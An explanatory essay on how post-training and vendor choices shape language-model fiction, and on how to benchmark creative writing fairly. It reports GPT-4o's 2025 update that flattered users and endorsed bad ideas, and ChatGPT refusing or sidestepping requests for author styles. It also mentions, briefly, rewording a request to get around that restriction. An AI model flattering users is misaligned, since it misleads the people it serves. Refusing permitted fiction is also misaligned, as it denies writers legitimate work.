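Several of these results are compatible even though their headlines conflict. The base model's poems, for example, were both the most original and, on the whole, the least liked. Shypula and colleagues agree with critics of post-training that it makes stories more alike, but they disagree about whether to count stories nobody would want to read when measuring variety. Whether those stories should count depends on the user. Somebody who wants one good story from one request should choose the tuned model, while a novelist looking for ideas in 50 bad drafts may do better with the base model.

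Tutone and colleagues found that a judge was biased towards AI stories, while Nik Khah and Bahreini found that training hardly increased a judge's preference for predictable stories. These results are also compatible, because the judges in the second study never compared a model's story with a human one. A judge might also favour AI prose for reasons other than predictability, such as its polish and explicit detail.

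The disagreement about predictability is partly factual. Sui found less predictable passages slightly better, while Tutone and colleagues found them slightly worse. Sui's scores came from a model trained on experts' choices, and Tutone and colleagues used people's ratings of amateur and AI stories, so the difference may come from the readers or the texts. Having experts and general readers rate the same stories would show which explains it.

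No study here has settled whether post-training increases the number of different stories that people consider good. Shypula and colleagues found that it does, but they used a model rather than people to judge quality. West and Potts used human readers, but only for four-line poems. A direct test would give base and tuned models the same human-written openings, have experts mark the stories worth reading, and count the different plots among them.

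## What vendors do not disclose about their models

The clearest evidence on tuning comes from models whose developers published every stage of training. With most commercial models, researchers have to guess how the vendor trained them, and a wrong guess can go unnoticed for months. In November 2022, Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* described strikingly uniform output from OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-002 and wrongly blamed it on RLHF, which OpenAI had not used to train that model.

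### The mistake about text-davinci-002

Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then working at the AI safety company Conjecture, wrote the post. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it gave almost the same reply every time, even at a temperature of 1, saying that the question has no single answer. The model often gave its next token a probability above 99 per cent. OpenAI's base model davinci answered the same question in many ways. Janus also asked both models for a random whole number from 0 to 100. Davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

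Janus saw something similar when text-davinci-002 continued a story about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, told in the clipped style of posts on the forum 4chan. The narrator kept leaving when the story had barely begun. OpenAI's training data can't have contained many stories like this one, so Janus concluded that the narrowing had spread well beyond the requests used in training.

Two more tests suggested that the model was not simply behaving as if at a lower temperature. When Janus changed some words midway through the answer about bugs, the model adapted to the change and then usually drifted back to the same ending, sometimes word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, but until then it followed the usual answer.

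RLHF seemed the obvious explanation, because OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT had described it and reinforcement learning often reduces variety. Janus discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, always attributing it to RLHF, and nobody objected. The only public hint that the training differed was a sidenote on OpenAI's blog, where OpenAI described the models on sale as using a "similar but slightly different training method".

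According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and the replies to it, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. It used RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003. OpenAI's new index of its models also showed that text-davinci-002 was built on the base model code-davinci-002. Janus had therefore blamed the wrong training method and compared the model with the wrong base.

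The observations of text-davinci-002 still hold after the correction, and they suggest that supervised fine-tuning can greatly narrow a model's output without reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues later measured a large loss of story variety at that stage in Olmo 3. The case against RLHF became weaker. Other researchers found that text-davinci-003 did not fixate on 97 when given the random-number prompt, and that davinci, at a low temperature, often made the lawyer leave early too.

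RLHF can still cause this kind of collapse. Janus retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about a model that the company accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Whatever the prompt, the model's continuation ended up describing a wedding party.

Even OpenAI's disclosure left the cause of text-davinci-002's habits uncertain. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, explained that the highly rated answers used to train it came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If one of those earlier models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have copied its habits, which would make RLHF indirectly responsible. Outsiders cannot check this without the training data.

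When vendors don't disclose how they trained a model, people can also overlook the effects of training entirely. Gwern, in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, complains that researchers who study computer poetry notice ChatGPT's persistent rhyming and conclude that language models are inherently bad at poems. ChatGPT's documentation contains nothing to correct that conclusion. Gwern thinks the rhyming likely comes from an interaction between RLHF, raters' tastes and the way models split words into tokens, but this is also a guess.

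### What can differ between two commercial models

If ChatGPT and Claude end the same story differently, the cause could be their base models, any part of their post-training, or something the vendors added when deploying them. Vendors disclose some of these much more fully than others.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what vendors disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, using the flagship model each had in May 2025. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may be due to a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and some of the others were stricter. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

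The table matches the questions in the index to the things that could change a story.

| What may differ | Possible effect on a story | What the index found |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training data | Names, settings and endings to copy | Companies met 31% of the questions on how they acquire data, on average |
| Aims of post-training | Whether the vendor trained for fiction at all | 7 of 13 list the abilities they trained for |
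| Reward signals | A preference for typical or comforting stories | About half describe their training stages and objectives; no question on what the reward favours |
| Safety training | Softer villains, refusals | 8 of 13 list their safety measures |
| Values training and system prompt | Moral tone, the assistant's persona | Companies met 67% of the questions on model behaviour, on average |
| Filters | Blocked or interrupted stories | Companies met 75% of the questions on safeguards in products, on average |
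| Routing | A different model writes the story | No question |
| Serving settings | Variety and coherence | A question on numerical precision, none on temperature or top-p |

For fiction, the lack of disclosure about training data may matter most. Hamilton and Mimno could count the lighthouses in Olmo 3's post-training stories because the Allen Institute for AI had published those stories. They couldn't do the same for Claude, which also tends to put lighthouses in its stories. OpenAI got credit for only one of the 12 questions on acquiring data, and Anthropic for three. Most of these questions are about training data as a whole, so a vendor could score well without disclosing which stories it used in instruction tuning.

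A company can accurately report that it used reinforcement learning on human preferences without saying whether the raters liked sad endings. Even a mild dislike of them could greatly change the model's stories, and no question in the index would reveal it.

Disclosure of safety training is better, but still too general to show how the training affects creative writing. Eight companies list their safety measures, and five of them match the measures to specific risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish results on how well the measures work, and no company gives outsiders enough to reproduce those results. The index does not cover side effects on writing, so a company could get full marks for its safety measures without checking whether its model now writes less convincing villains.

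Anthropic, IBM and AI21 Labs met all four criteria on model behaviour, OpenAI and Google met three, and Mistral met none. One criterion is disclosure of the default system prompt for at least one product or other distribution channel. Researchers can check a disclosed prompt for instructions about fiction, but prompts in other channels may differ. A vendor's written rules on fiction describe the behaviour it wants from a model but not how it trained the model to comply.

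When a vendor routes requests among several models, the product name doesn't identify which one wrote a story. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes a router that sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons at length. It lists signals the router uses, such as the request's complexity, but not in a way that lets a user predict which model will write a particular story. A long, detailed prompt might go to a different model than a bare request for a story, in which case comparing the results would also compare the two models.

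Serving settings are easier to overlook. Vendors often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run and can slightly change its output. The index covers quantisation but not the temperature or top-p used in a chat product. If a researcher finds that one vendor's chatbot writes more varied stories, the only reason may be that it runs at a higher temperature.

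Publishing the weights solves some of these problems, since researchers can run the model themselves, without the vendor's filters, router or system prompt. It does not reveal the training data or the rewards. Alibaba and DeepSeek both published the weights of their flagship models, yet they scored only 26 and 32 on the index. Companies with open weights do score higher on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of the difference.

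The researchers may have missed some public information and recorded it as undisclosed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit their own reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent in a year. For Anthropic and five others, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent, then sent the companies the results to correct.

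The EU's AI Act may close part of this gap. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to improve disclosure, which would help researchers learn, for example, whether a vendor trained on novels. It would help much less with understanding the rewards used in training, because a summary of data sources need not include the reasons one story received a higher reward than another.

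### Changes to a model already in use

A vendor can also change a model after release without changing its name. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but Wan and colleagues found that six of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. A change log may also omit changes that a writer would notice.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was unusually specific. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and users in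 a trial seemed to like it.

The model was still called GPT-4o during those days. A researcher collecting its stories that week would have sampled a model trained with a different reward, and might have reported the results as typical of GPT-4o. It is unknown whether the flattery affected fiction. Users could plausibly give higher ratings to agreeable stories as well as agreeable advice, but OpenAI's account was about conversations.

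The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) describes a change in July 2026 to how ChatGPT handles requests to imitate authors. On 15 July, a research outlet called No Latency published an audit of five chatbots, based on 35 responses, in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still agreed to imitate dead ones. By 27 July, the technology site Ars Technica found that ChatGPT was also avoiding requests to imitate dead authors, including Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway.

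ChatGPT usually declined to imitate a named author and then wrote something else. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* reports that, when asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, ChatGPT explained that her works were still under copyright, then wrote a story with qualities she is known for. Engadget considered this more of a disclaimer than a firm refusal. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, describes a Fast Company test in which a request for John Steinbeck's style produced an unrequested 750-word story about the Depression. Describing an author's style without naming the author might still get around the restriction.

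The reports disagree about which authors ChatGPT refuses to imitate. The Next Web infers from the Christie reply that it now refuses any author whose work is still in copyright. Consistent with this, Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, found that ChatGPT would not rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in the exact style of Stephen King but would do so in the style of Christopher Marlowe or William Shakespeare. Copyright can't explain the case of Dickens, though, because he died in 1870. OpenAI may have been introducing the change gradually, different accounts may have had different versions, or the model may have applied a vague instruction inconsistently. Each journalist tried only a few prompts, which is not enough to tell.

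It is also unclear which part of the product changed. OpenAI could have added a line to the system prompt, installed a filter or retrained the model. The Next Web notes that the Model Spec published the previous December contained no such rule for text. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment. Journalists suspect a legal motive, since authors are suing the company over its training data. This is plausible, although US copyright law protects particular wording rather than style in general.

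The other chatbots in the audit were not all so strict. Google's Gemini imitated living authors without comment, while Claude and Microsoft's Copilot did so with caveats about originality. Perplexity refused. A comparison of how well these products imitate authors would therefore partly measure their vendors' policies, and it could go out of date within days. For example, if someone repeated Chakrabarty and Dhillon's imitation experiment through ChatGPT after July 2026, they might get passages written in a mood chosen by ChatGPT. Low ratings from experts would then not show that the model had lost the ability to imitate.

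### Testing whether an interface serves the model it names

Researchers who can't run a large open model themselves often rent it from a hosting company, which may have quantised the model, changed its settings or replaced it with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to check for such changes by comparing the host's answers with answers from the published weights.

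They used a statistic that compares how closely two sets of answers match:

> difference = average match within the reference answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

As a simplified example, suppose the model only has to name a heroine, and two answers match (a score of 1) if they give the same name. The published model chooses Mara half the time and Elara half the time, while the host's version chooses Mara 90 per cent of the time and Elara 10 per cent. Two of the published model's answers match with probability 0.5, two of the host's with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.5 + 0.82 − (2 × 0.5), or 0.32. It would be zero if the two versions chose each name equally often. Real samples rarely give exactly zero even then, so the test must also estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

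For longer answers, Gao and colleagues compared the texts position by position. With an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against various changes to a model, so it would typically detect such a change about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial interfaces to four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights.

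The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, so the 11 hosts were not necessarily cheating. Quantisation or a software error could produce the same result. A detectable difference may also be too small for a reader to notice in a story. But output diversity is a property of the distribution of answers, so even an honest cost-saving change could bias a measurement of it.

A host that wants to hide a substitution can make the test much less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined several ways of detecting substitutions. Methods that used only the text of the answers had trouble detecting subtle changes such as quantisation, and hosts that sent only some requests to a cheaper model. Comparing token probabilities worked better, but many interfaces do not provide them. The paper suggests using secure hardware that can prove which model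 it is running, which would require the host's cooperation.

Closed models such as GPT and Claude have no published weights to compare with. A researcher can still run the same kind of test on one interface at two dates, which could reveal that something had changed, but only for the kinds of prompt tested. Prompts that never mentioned an author would probably have missed ChatGPT's new refusals.

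### Why a base model is often no remedy

Outside researchers cannot compare the best-known products with their base models, which would be the natural way to find out what the vendors' additions do. Anthropic has not released a base version of Claude, and Google has not released one of Gemini, although it publishes base versions of its smaller Gemma models. OpenAI withdrew general access to code-davinci-002, the base model behind text-davinci-002, in 2023 and did not sell general access to GPT-4's base model.

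OpenAI has offered a base model called davinci-002, but its documentation (OpenAI, *davinci-002*) describes it as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models, and the model's knowledge ends in September 2021. Comparing it with a current version of ChatGPT would repeat Janus's mistake on a larger scale.

Open families vary in what they provide. The table covers several that researchers have used, or could use, to study fiction.

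| Family | Base model | Checkpoints between stages of post-training | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Published | Published | Published |
| Tülu 3 | Published by Meta, as Llama 3.1 | Published | Published |
| Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 | Published | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Researchers can separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference optimisation only for the models in the first two rows, which is why so much of the evidence on individual stages comes from the Allen Institute for AI. For models in the third row, they can measure only the combined effect of post-training. The gpt-oss models have open weights but no published base model to compare them with. Availability can also vary within a model family. In 2025, Alibaba published base versions of the smaller Qwen3 models but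 not of the largest.

A published base model may not be a pure text predictor either. Alibaba added instruction data to base training for Qwen2, the generation before Qwen2.5, according to its technical report. The developers of Olmo 3 also included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the last part of base training. This prepares the model for post-training, but it may also teach the base model some of an assistant's habits. If so, the difference between base and tuned stories will understate how much those habits owe to instruction data.

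Chatbot writing on the web causes a similar problem, even when the developer doesn't deliberately add any to the training data. The age of davinci-002 is an advantage here. Its training data ends more than a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so people should have written almost all the stories in it.

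## How to benchmark creative writing when the training is unknown

A researcher can test a model's stories fairly without knowing how the vendor trained it, as long as the test suits the question. A novelist choosing between two subscriptions wants to know which product writes better. Someone studying DPO wants to know what that stage changed, and someone who suspects that post-training made a model's writing worse wants to know what the base model could have written.

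The novelist's comparison should include everything the vendor adds, such as the system prompt, the filters and the default temperature, because subscribers get all of it. The result then applies to the two products as they were on the test dates. It cannot show which part of either product caused a difference, as Janus's mistake about text-davinci-002 illustrates.

Measuring the effect of a training stage requires checkpoints from just before and just after it, which limits researchers to open model families such as Olmo 3. To estimate what a base model can do, they need to give it human-written openings that keep it on task, draw many samples, and have readers pick the best. Nobody outside Anthropic and Google can do this for Claude or Gemini. Trying many prompts on a closed model gives a lower bound on what it can currently do, but doesn't show whether post-training added or removed a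 skill.

### Separating the prompt from the training

Even with open weights, researchers usually give the base model raw text and the tuned model a chat template. Testing both models with both kinds of prompt separates the effect of the prompt from that of the training. Suppose a researcher measures output diversity for one prompt and gets these invented scores:

| Weights | Raw text | Chat-like prompt |
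|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Tuned | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The usual comparison is between the base model given raw text, which scores 0.60, and the tuned model given a chat-like prompt, which scores 0.25. If both models get raw text, the gap is 0.25, so training accounts for 0.25 of the original 0.35 gap and the chat-like prompt for the other 0.10. If both get the chat-like prompt, training accounts for 0.20 and the prompt for 0.15. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the chat-like prompt reduces variety more in the base model than in the tuned one, which has less left to lose. A researcher should publish all four scores and give training's share as 0.20 to 0.25.

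Both models should get the same chat-like prompt. A base model's training data may include few or none of a chat template's special markers, so the test is fairer with a plain-text instruction or the plain words "user" and "assistant".

Li and colleagues' control experiment tested three of the four combinations of model and prompt, omitting the tuned model with raw text. For the *New Yorker* stories, the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity was 79.0 per cent for the base model with raw text, 68.9 per cent for the base model with the instruction, and 20.7 per cent for the tuned model with the instruction. The instruction therefore explains about 10 points of the 58-point drop. It lowered conflict but raised surprise and curiosity, while training lowered all three. For variance in style, the instruction explained most of the gap. The effects of the prompt and training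 therefore have to be separated for each measure.

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested a different three of the four combinations of model and prompt. They gave the tuned models both kinds of prompt but the base models only plain text. One more condition would have let either study cover all four.

The way a user delivers a request also affects the writing, even with the same weights. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 160 story briefs, with each brief delivered either all at once or one requirement at a time over five to nine turns. In one brief, a maintenance worker on a spaceship thinks she is the last human alive but is an android with a broken memory chip. In the gradual version, the model started the story before receiving the detail about the chip.

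Singh and colleagues scored only the final story, using

> creative integrity = share of requirements met × (structure score − 1) / 4

where the structure score runs from 1 to 5. A story that meets 90 per cent of its requirements and scores 3 for structure gets 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The average fell from 0.488 with the complete brief to 0.347 with gradual delivery. Google's Gemma 4 12B kept 88 per cent of its score and IBM's Granite 4 H Tiny only 45 per cent. The ranking of the six models did not change, but Qwen 3.5 9B's lead over GPT-OSS 20B shrank from 0.034 to 0.008. Most benchmarks send one complete prompt, so their scores may be a poor guide for a writer who develops a story in conversation.

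### Counting refusals

Suppose model A averages 8.0 out of 10 on the 170 prompts it answers and refuses 30 others, while model B averages 7.4 on all 200. A leads by 0.6 if the researcher drops the refusals, but B leads by 0.6 if refusals count as zero, because A's average falls to 6.8. A reader who sees only the final ranking cannot tell how the researcher handled refusals.

Neither rule is satisfactory. Dropping refusals rewards a model for avoiding difficult subjects, and a zero treats a polite refusal as the worst story imaginable. It is better to report refusals and quality separately, and to divide both by theme. The invented totals above could come from results like these:

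| Theme | Prompts | A refuses | A's quality | B refuses | B's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 150 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Dark | 50 | 30 | 7.25 | 0 | 6.8 |

Model A is the better choice for a children's author, but a crime writer might prefer Model B because A refuses 30 of the 50 dark prompts. A's apparent lead on dark stories is doubtful, since the 20 prompts it accepted may have been the mildest, while B's average covers all 50. Comparing both models on only those 20 prompts would remove that problem.

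In an April 2026 run of the Lech Mazur Writing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of 400 story prompts. The ranking used only completed stories and disclosed the refusals in a note, which is reasonable as long as people read it.

Retrying until a model completes a story hides its failures if only the completed stories are scored. In *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) needed more than 100 attempts to get five complete stories from Microsoft's Bing Chat, because a filter kept deleting them before they were finished. Those five averaged 69.5 out of 100, close to the human writers' 70.1. If every failed attempt had counted as zero, Bing would have scored below 4. The researchers disclosed the problem and argued that the surviving stories were what a user could actually obtain, but a user would have needed more than 20 attempts per story on average.

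A benchmark should also have separate categories for partial refusals, such as when a model writes half the story, moves a violent scene off the page, or adds a warning at the end.

### Matching settings and length

Every model in a comparison should run at the same temperature and top-p where the interface allows it. But the same settings do not affect all models equally, because many tuned models respond much less to temperature than base models do. Testing at two or three temperatures shows whether the result depends on the setting, and lets evaluators compare models at temperatures where their stories are about equally good.

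Length matters because a longer story has more room to please a judge. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) asked models to revise a short story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements in about 500 words. It multiplied a coherence score by the share of requirements met, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for three stages of the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo, with the scores for 7 requirements calculated from the published differences.

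| OLMo version | 7 requirements | 39 requirements | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.38 | 0.20 | 531 words |
| After instruction tuning | 0.55 | 0.33 | 572 words |
| After DPO | 0.71 | 0.37 | 843 words |

DPO seems to have improved the stories, mainly when there were few requirements. But the DPO model far exceeded the length limit, and Atmakuru and colleagues acknowledge that the extra words may explain its higher score with 39 requirements.

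They also treat a smaller drop between the two columns as a sign of greater creativity, since a model that is retelling familiar stories should do worse as requirements are added. The base model is the most creative of the three by that measure, with a drop of 0.18 compared with 0.34 after DPO. But it also started with the lowest score, so it had less room to fall, and comparing drops means little unless the models start from similar scores.

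A researcher can control length by asking for a fixed number of words and discarding stories far from that length, or by cutting every story to the same size. Cutting removes the endings of longer stories, where many of the lessons and reconciliations that writers dislike would appear. For example, the judges of EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a widely used benchmark, are given only the first 4,000 characters of a story (roughly 700 words), according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation.

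### Measuring variety

One story per prompt can show quality but not output diversity. Five stories per prompt give ten pairs to compare, and twenty give 190. Each story should come from a separate conversation, so that the model's earlier answers are not in its context.

Different measures of variety can give opposite results for the same stories. Li and colleagues sampled five continuations of each opening. Instruction tuning reduced the variance in style but raised the average distance between continuations to 114 per cent of the base model's level. Variance squares the distances, so a few wild continuations probably added a lot to the base model's variance. After DPO, the average distance fell to 73 per cent, and both measures were well below the base model's level. Either measure alone would therefore have shown that DPO reduced variety, but the conclusion about instruction tuning would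 have depended on the measure.

Shorter tests of creativity cannot replace comparing stories. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) examined several tests that psychologists designed for people, or that were derived from such tests. In one of these, the Divergent Association Task, a person or model names ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between them. This test predicted creative-writing scores best, but no test significantly predicted how varied a model's repeated answers would be.

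GPT-5.4 scored highest on the task, yet it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. The words within each list were varied, but the lists resembled one another. The task is also easy to score well on without any creativity. A simple program that picks distant words scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

A measure of variety also needs to count only outputs that meet a minimum standard of quality, as the simplest form of Shypula and colleagues' effective semantic diversity does. The researcher should set that standard before seeing the results and also report results for a stricter and a looser one. A base model might beat another model only under the looser standard, and a writer would learn more from knowing that than from a single combined score.

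### Choosing human writers and checking judges

The choice of human writers for comparison needs as much thought as the choice of models. *Narrative Flattening* showed that the same model's writing can look close to human writing or far from it, depending on whose stories it is compared with.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams found that the best models matched or slightly outscored creative-writing students, while a study from the same year by Tuhin Chakrabarty and others found that models' stories were clearly worse than published *New Yorker* stories. In the first study, the students and models wrote from the same prompt, but in the second, the models had to follow the plots of stories the *New Yorker* authors had written freely. Comparing models with two groups, such as students and published authors, would show whether a model is better than an amateur, as good as a professional, or neither.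 Both groups should write from the same prompt as the models.

Model judges need testing before anyone relies on them. The scrambled-text test is an easy first check, since a judge that prefers shuffled words can't be trusted to rank stories. A harder test uses pairs of texts that lack obvious clues to which one is better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) draws on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, in which the texts were matched for length and checked for grammatical and factual errors. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A judge that agrees with them on these pairs must be responding to something other than length and correct grammar.

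When Tutone and colleagues first had their judge model score all 11 qualities in one answer, the scores tended to rise and fall together, so a fluent but derivative story could get a high mark for originality as well. Asking about each quality separately should reduce this halo effect. They also chose an open-weight judge so that others could repeat the evaluation, accepting that a commercial model might agree slightly more with people.

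Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much 20 models favoured their own answers when acting as judges, and found that more capable models were often no less biased and sometimes more so. A model should therefore not be the only judge of its own stories, and preferably not of stories by other models from the same vendor.

Repeating a judgement reduces only random error. If a judge picks the better story 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of seven attempts will be right about 71 per cent of the time. But a judge that always prefers more metaphors will make the same mistake seven times. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which describes repeating each comparison seven times, therefore treats win rates as indicators of relative quality rather than precise estimates. Researchers can estimate some shared biases with a statistical model. Britain's AI Security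 Institute (UK AISI) describes one in which each score depends on the type of judge, the length of the answer and the language model that wrote it, so that a preference for long answers is not mistaken for a difference in skill.

### From one pterodactyl to the current leaderboards

*A Confederacy of Models* was among the first broad comparisons of language models as writers, with several good controls. Twelve tuned models each wrote five stories about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. The prompt was so odd that the models were unlikely to have seen a similar story. Five students wrote from the same prompt, and ten trained raters scored the stories on ten criteria without knowing who had written them. Every rater scored each model and the human group once, so no model could benefit from having more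 lenient raters than the others.

GPT-4 averaged 80.2 out of 100, Claude 74.4 and the students 70.1, although the students scored highest for originality. With only ten ratings for each group, the difference between GPT-4 and the students could have been chance. When Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams counted each of the ten criteria as a separate observation, GPT-4's lead became highly significant. That overstates the evidence, because each group's 100 scores came from ten readings of five stories, and a rater who liked a story probably scored it higher on several criteria. The researchers also stress that results from a single comic prompt are weak evidence about other fiction.

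The study left out base models because they generally cannot handle this kind of request. It therefore compared products and tuned models but could not measure the effect of tuning. The leaderboards that followed have the same limitation, though people often cite them as evidence about training.

Schapiro and colleagues describe three of the leading creative-writing benchmarks, along with two benchmarks of output diversity. They also calculated how closely each one's scores follow MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning:

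| Benchmark | What the model does | What decides the score | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | Answers users' own prompts | Users choose between two answers | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Answers 32 difficult prompts | A Claude model compares stories | 0.77 |
| Lech Mazur Writing | Works assigned elements into a story | A panel of models scores each story | 0.47 |
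| NoveltyBench | Answers open requests repeatedly | Number and quality of distinct answers | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | Answers open requests repeatedly | Average difference in meaning | −0.59 |

A correlation of 0.87 means that general ability statistically accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in Arena scores. A high Arena rank may therefore reflect general ability rather than good training for fiction. On the two diversity benchmarks, more capable models tend to score worse because their answers are more similar. Scores on a creative-writing leaderboard can therefore keep rising while the top models' stories become more alike. However, most of the diversity prompts don't call for stories, and the figures come from different sets of models, so small differences between them mean little.

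According to its documentation, EQ-Bench uses prompts involving humour, romance, physical space and unusual narrators to expose models' weaknesses rather than bring out their best work. Each model answers every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7. The judge compares stories on nine criteria, two of which penalise showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. A separate column counts words that language models are known to overuse, which might catch some convergence across prompts, but only in those words.

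The benchmark does not correct for any preference its judge may have for its own writing, and the judge marks down models that tend towards erotica. It is unclear whether the judge prefers cheerful stories to dark ones. If it does, safety training could raise a model's score by softening its stories.

EQ-Bench has also tested judges directly, and its *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes the 2024 version of the test. Each judge scored 19 pieces by each of 19 models on 36 criteria. Half of the judge's mark came from correlations and half from how widely and reliably it separated the models. Clear separation is useful for a leaderboard, but a judge could achieve it by consistently rewarding elaborate vocabulary.

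Surge AI makes a similar complaint about EQ-Bench, the main leaderboard. By Surge AI's analysis, the EQ-Bench grader agreed with expert writers 43 per cent of the time at its lowest, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two texts. In one example, a user wanted a story about leaving school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The grader preferred the version crowded with metaphors on seven of nine criteria, including coherence, while an expert found it excessive "to the point of parody".

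Surge AI's alternative, Hemingway-bench, uses more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets and other professionals. The company also criticises Arena, where users may spend only seconds on a vote and reward whichever answer makes the better first impression. Its criticisms are plausible and consistent with the gap between expert and general readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment. But Surge AI runs the platform that supplied the professionals for Hemingway-bench, so it has a commercial interest in promoting expert evaluation. Hemingway-bench also includes emails and business documents, so its overall ranking does not measure fiction alone.

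### Keeping results comparable over time

A model's score can change even if its stories stay the same, because some benchmarks rate models relative to each other. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains why the research group stopped updating its copy of that benchmark's results in August 2025. In the original version, each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, and seven model judges scored them from 0 to 10. Later versions rank models by comparing pairs of stories, and set the average rating of the models in the pool to zero. Suppose three models have ratings of 2, 0 and −2. If a fourth joins at −4, the average falls to −1, and recentring raises the original three to 3, 1 and −1.

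EQ-Bench limits this drift by fixing two models' ratings, DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the small Ministral 3B at 200. Fixed ratings do not help when the benchmark itself changes. When top scores started bunching together in 2024, EQ-Bench removed some prompts and replaced the Claude model it used as a judge with another Claude model. Scores from before and after such a change should go in separate tables.

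A benchmark also needs to record when each model was used. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams recorded when they used each product and published all the stories, so others can rate the same stories again even if they can't generate new ones with the same models. Repeating part of the test a week later would show how much the results vary when no change to the model has been announced.

The margin of error should reflect the number of prompts, since 1,000 stories from one prompt are still evidence about only that prompt. Singh and colleagues handled this well. They repeatedly sampled 160 briefs with replacement from their original 160, kept all six models' results for each brief together, and measured how much the averages moved.

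### What to report

A published comparison should state:

- the question, and whether the claim is about a product, a training stage or a base model
- the exact model versions, interfaces and dates, with any known system prompt
- the full prompts, the chat template if there was one, and the sampling settings
- the number of prompts, samples per prompt and repeat runs
- refusals, partial refusals and blocked stories, by theme
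- the length of the stories, and any cutting or discarding
- quality and output diversity as separate results, with the quality floor
- who wrote the human stories, and from what prompt
- who or what judged the stories, how the judge performed on test pairs, and the margin of error

Researchers should also publish the stories wherever copyright and privacy allow.

A justified claim about two closed products might read: "Between 2 and 9 November 2026, at default settings, product A's stories for 100 prompts were more alike than product B's on both measures, counting only stories that readers found acceptable. Product A refused 12 prompts and product B refused 2. The test cannot show which part of either product caused the difference."

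The same data would not justify the claim that safety training has made product A less creative than product B. The test did not vary safety training, and greater similarity between stories does not show that any one of them is less original. With open checkpoints from before and after DPO, a researcher who kept the prompt and settings the same could conclude that DPO reduced the variety of stories in one model family.
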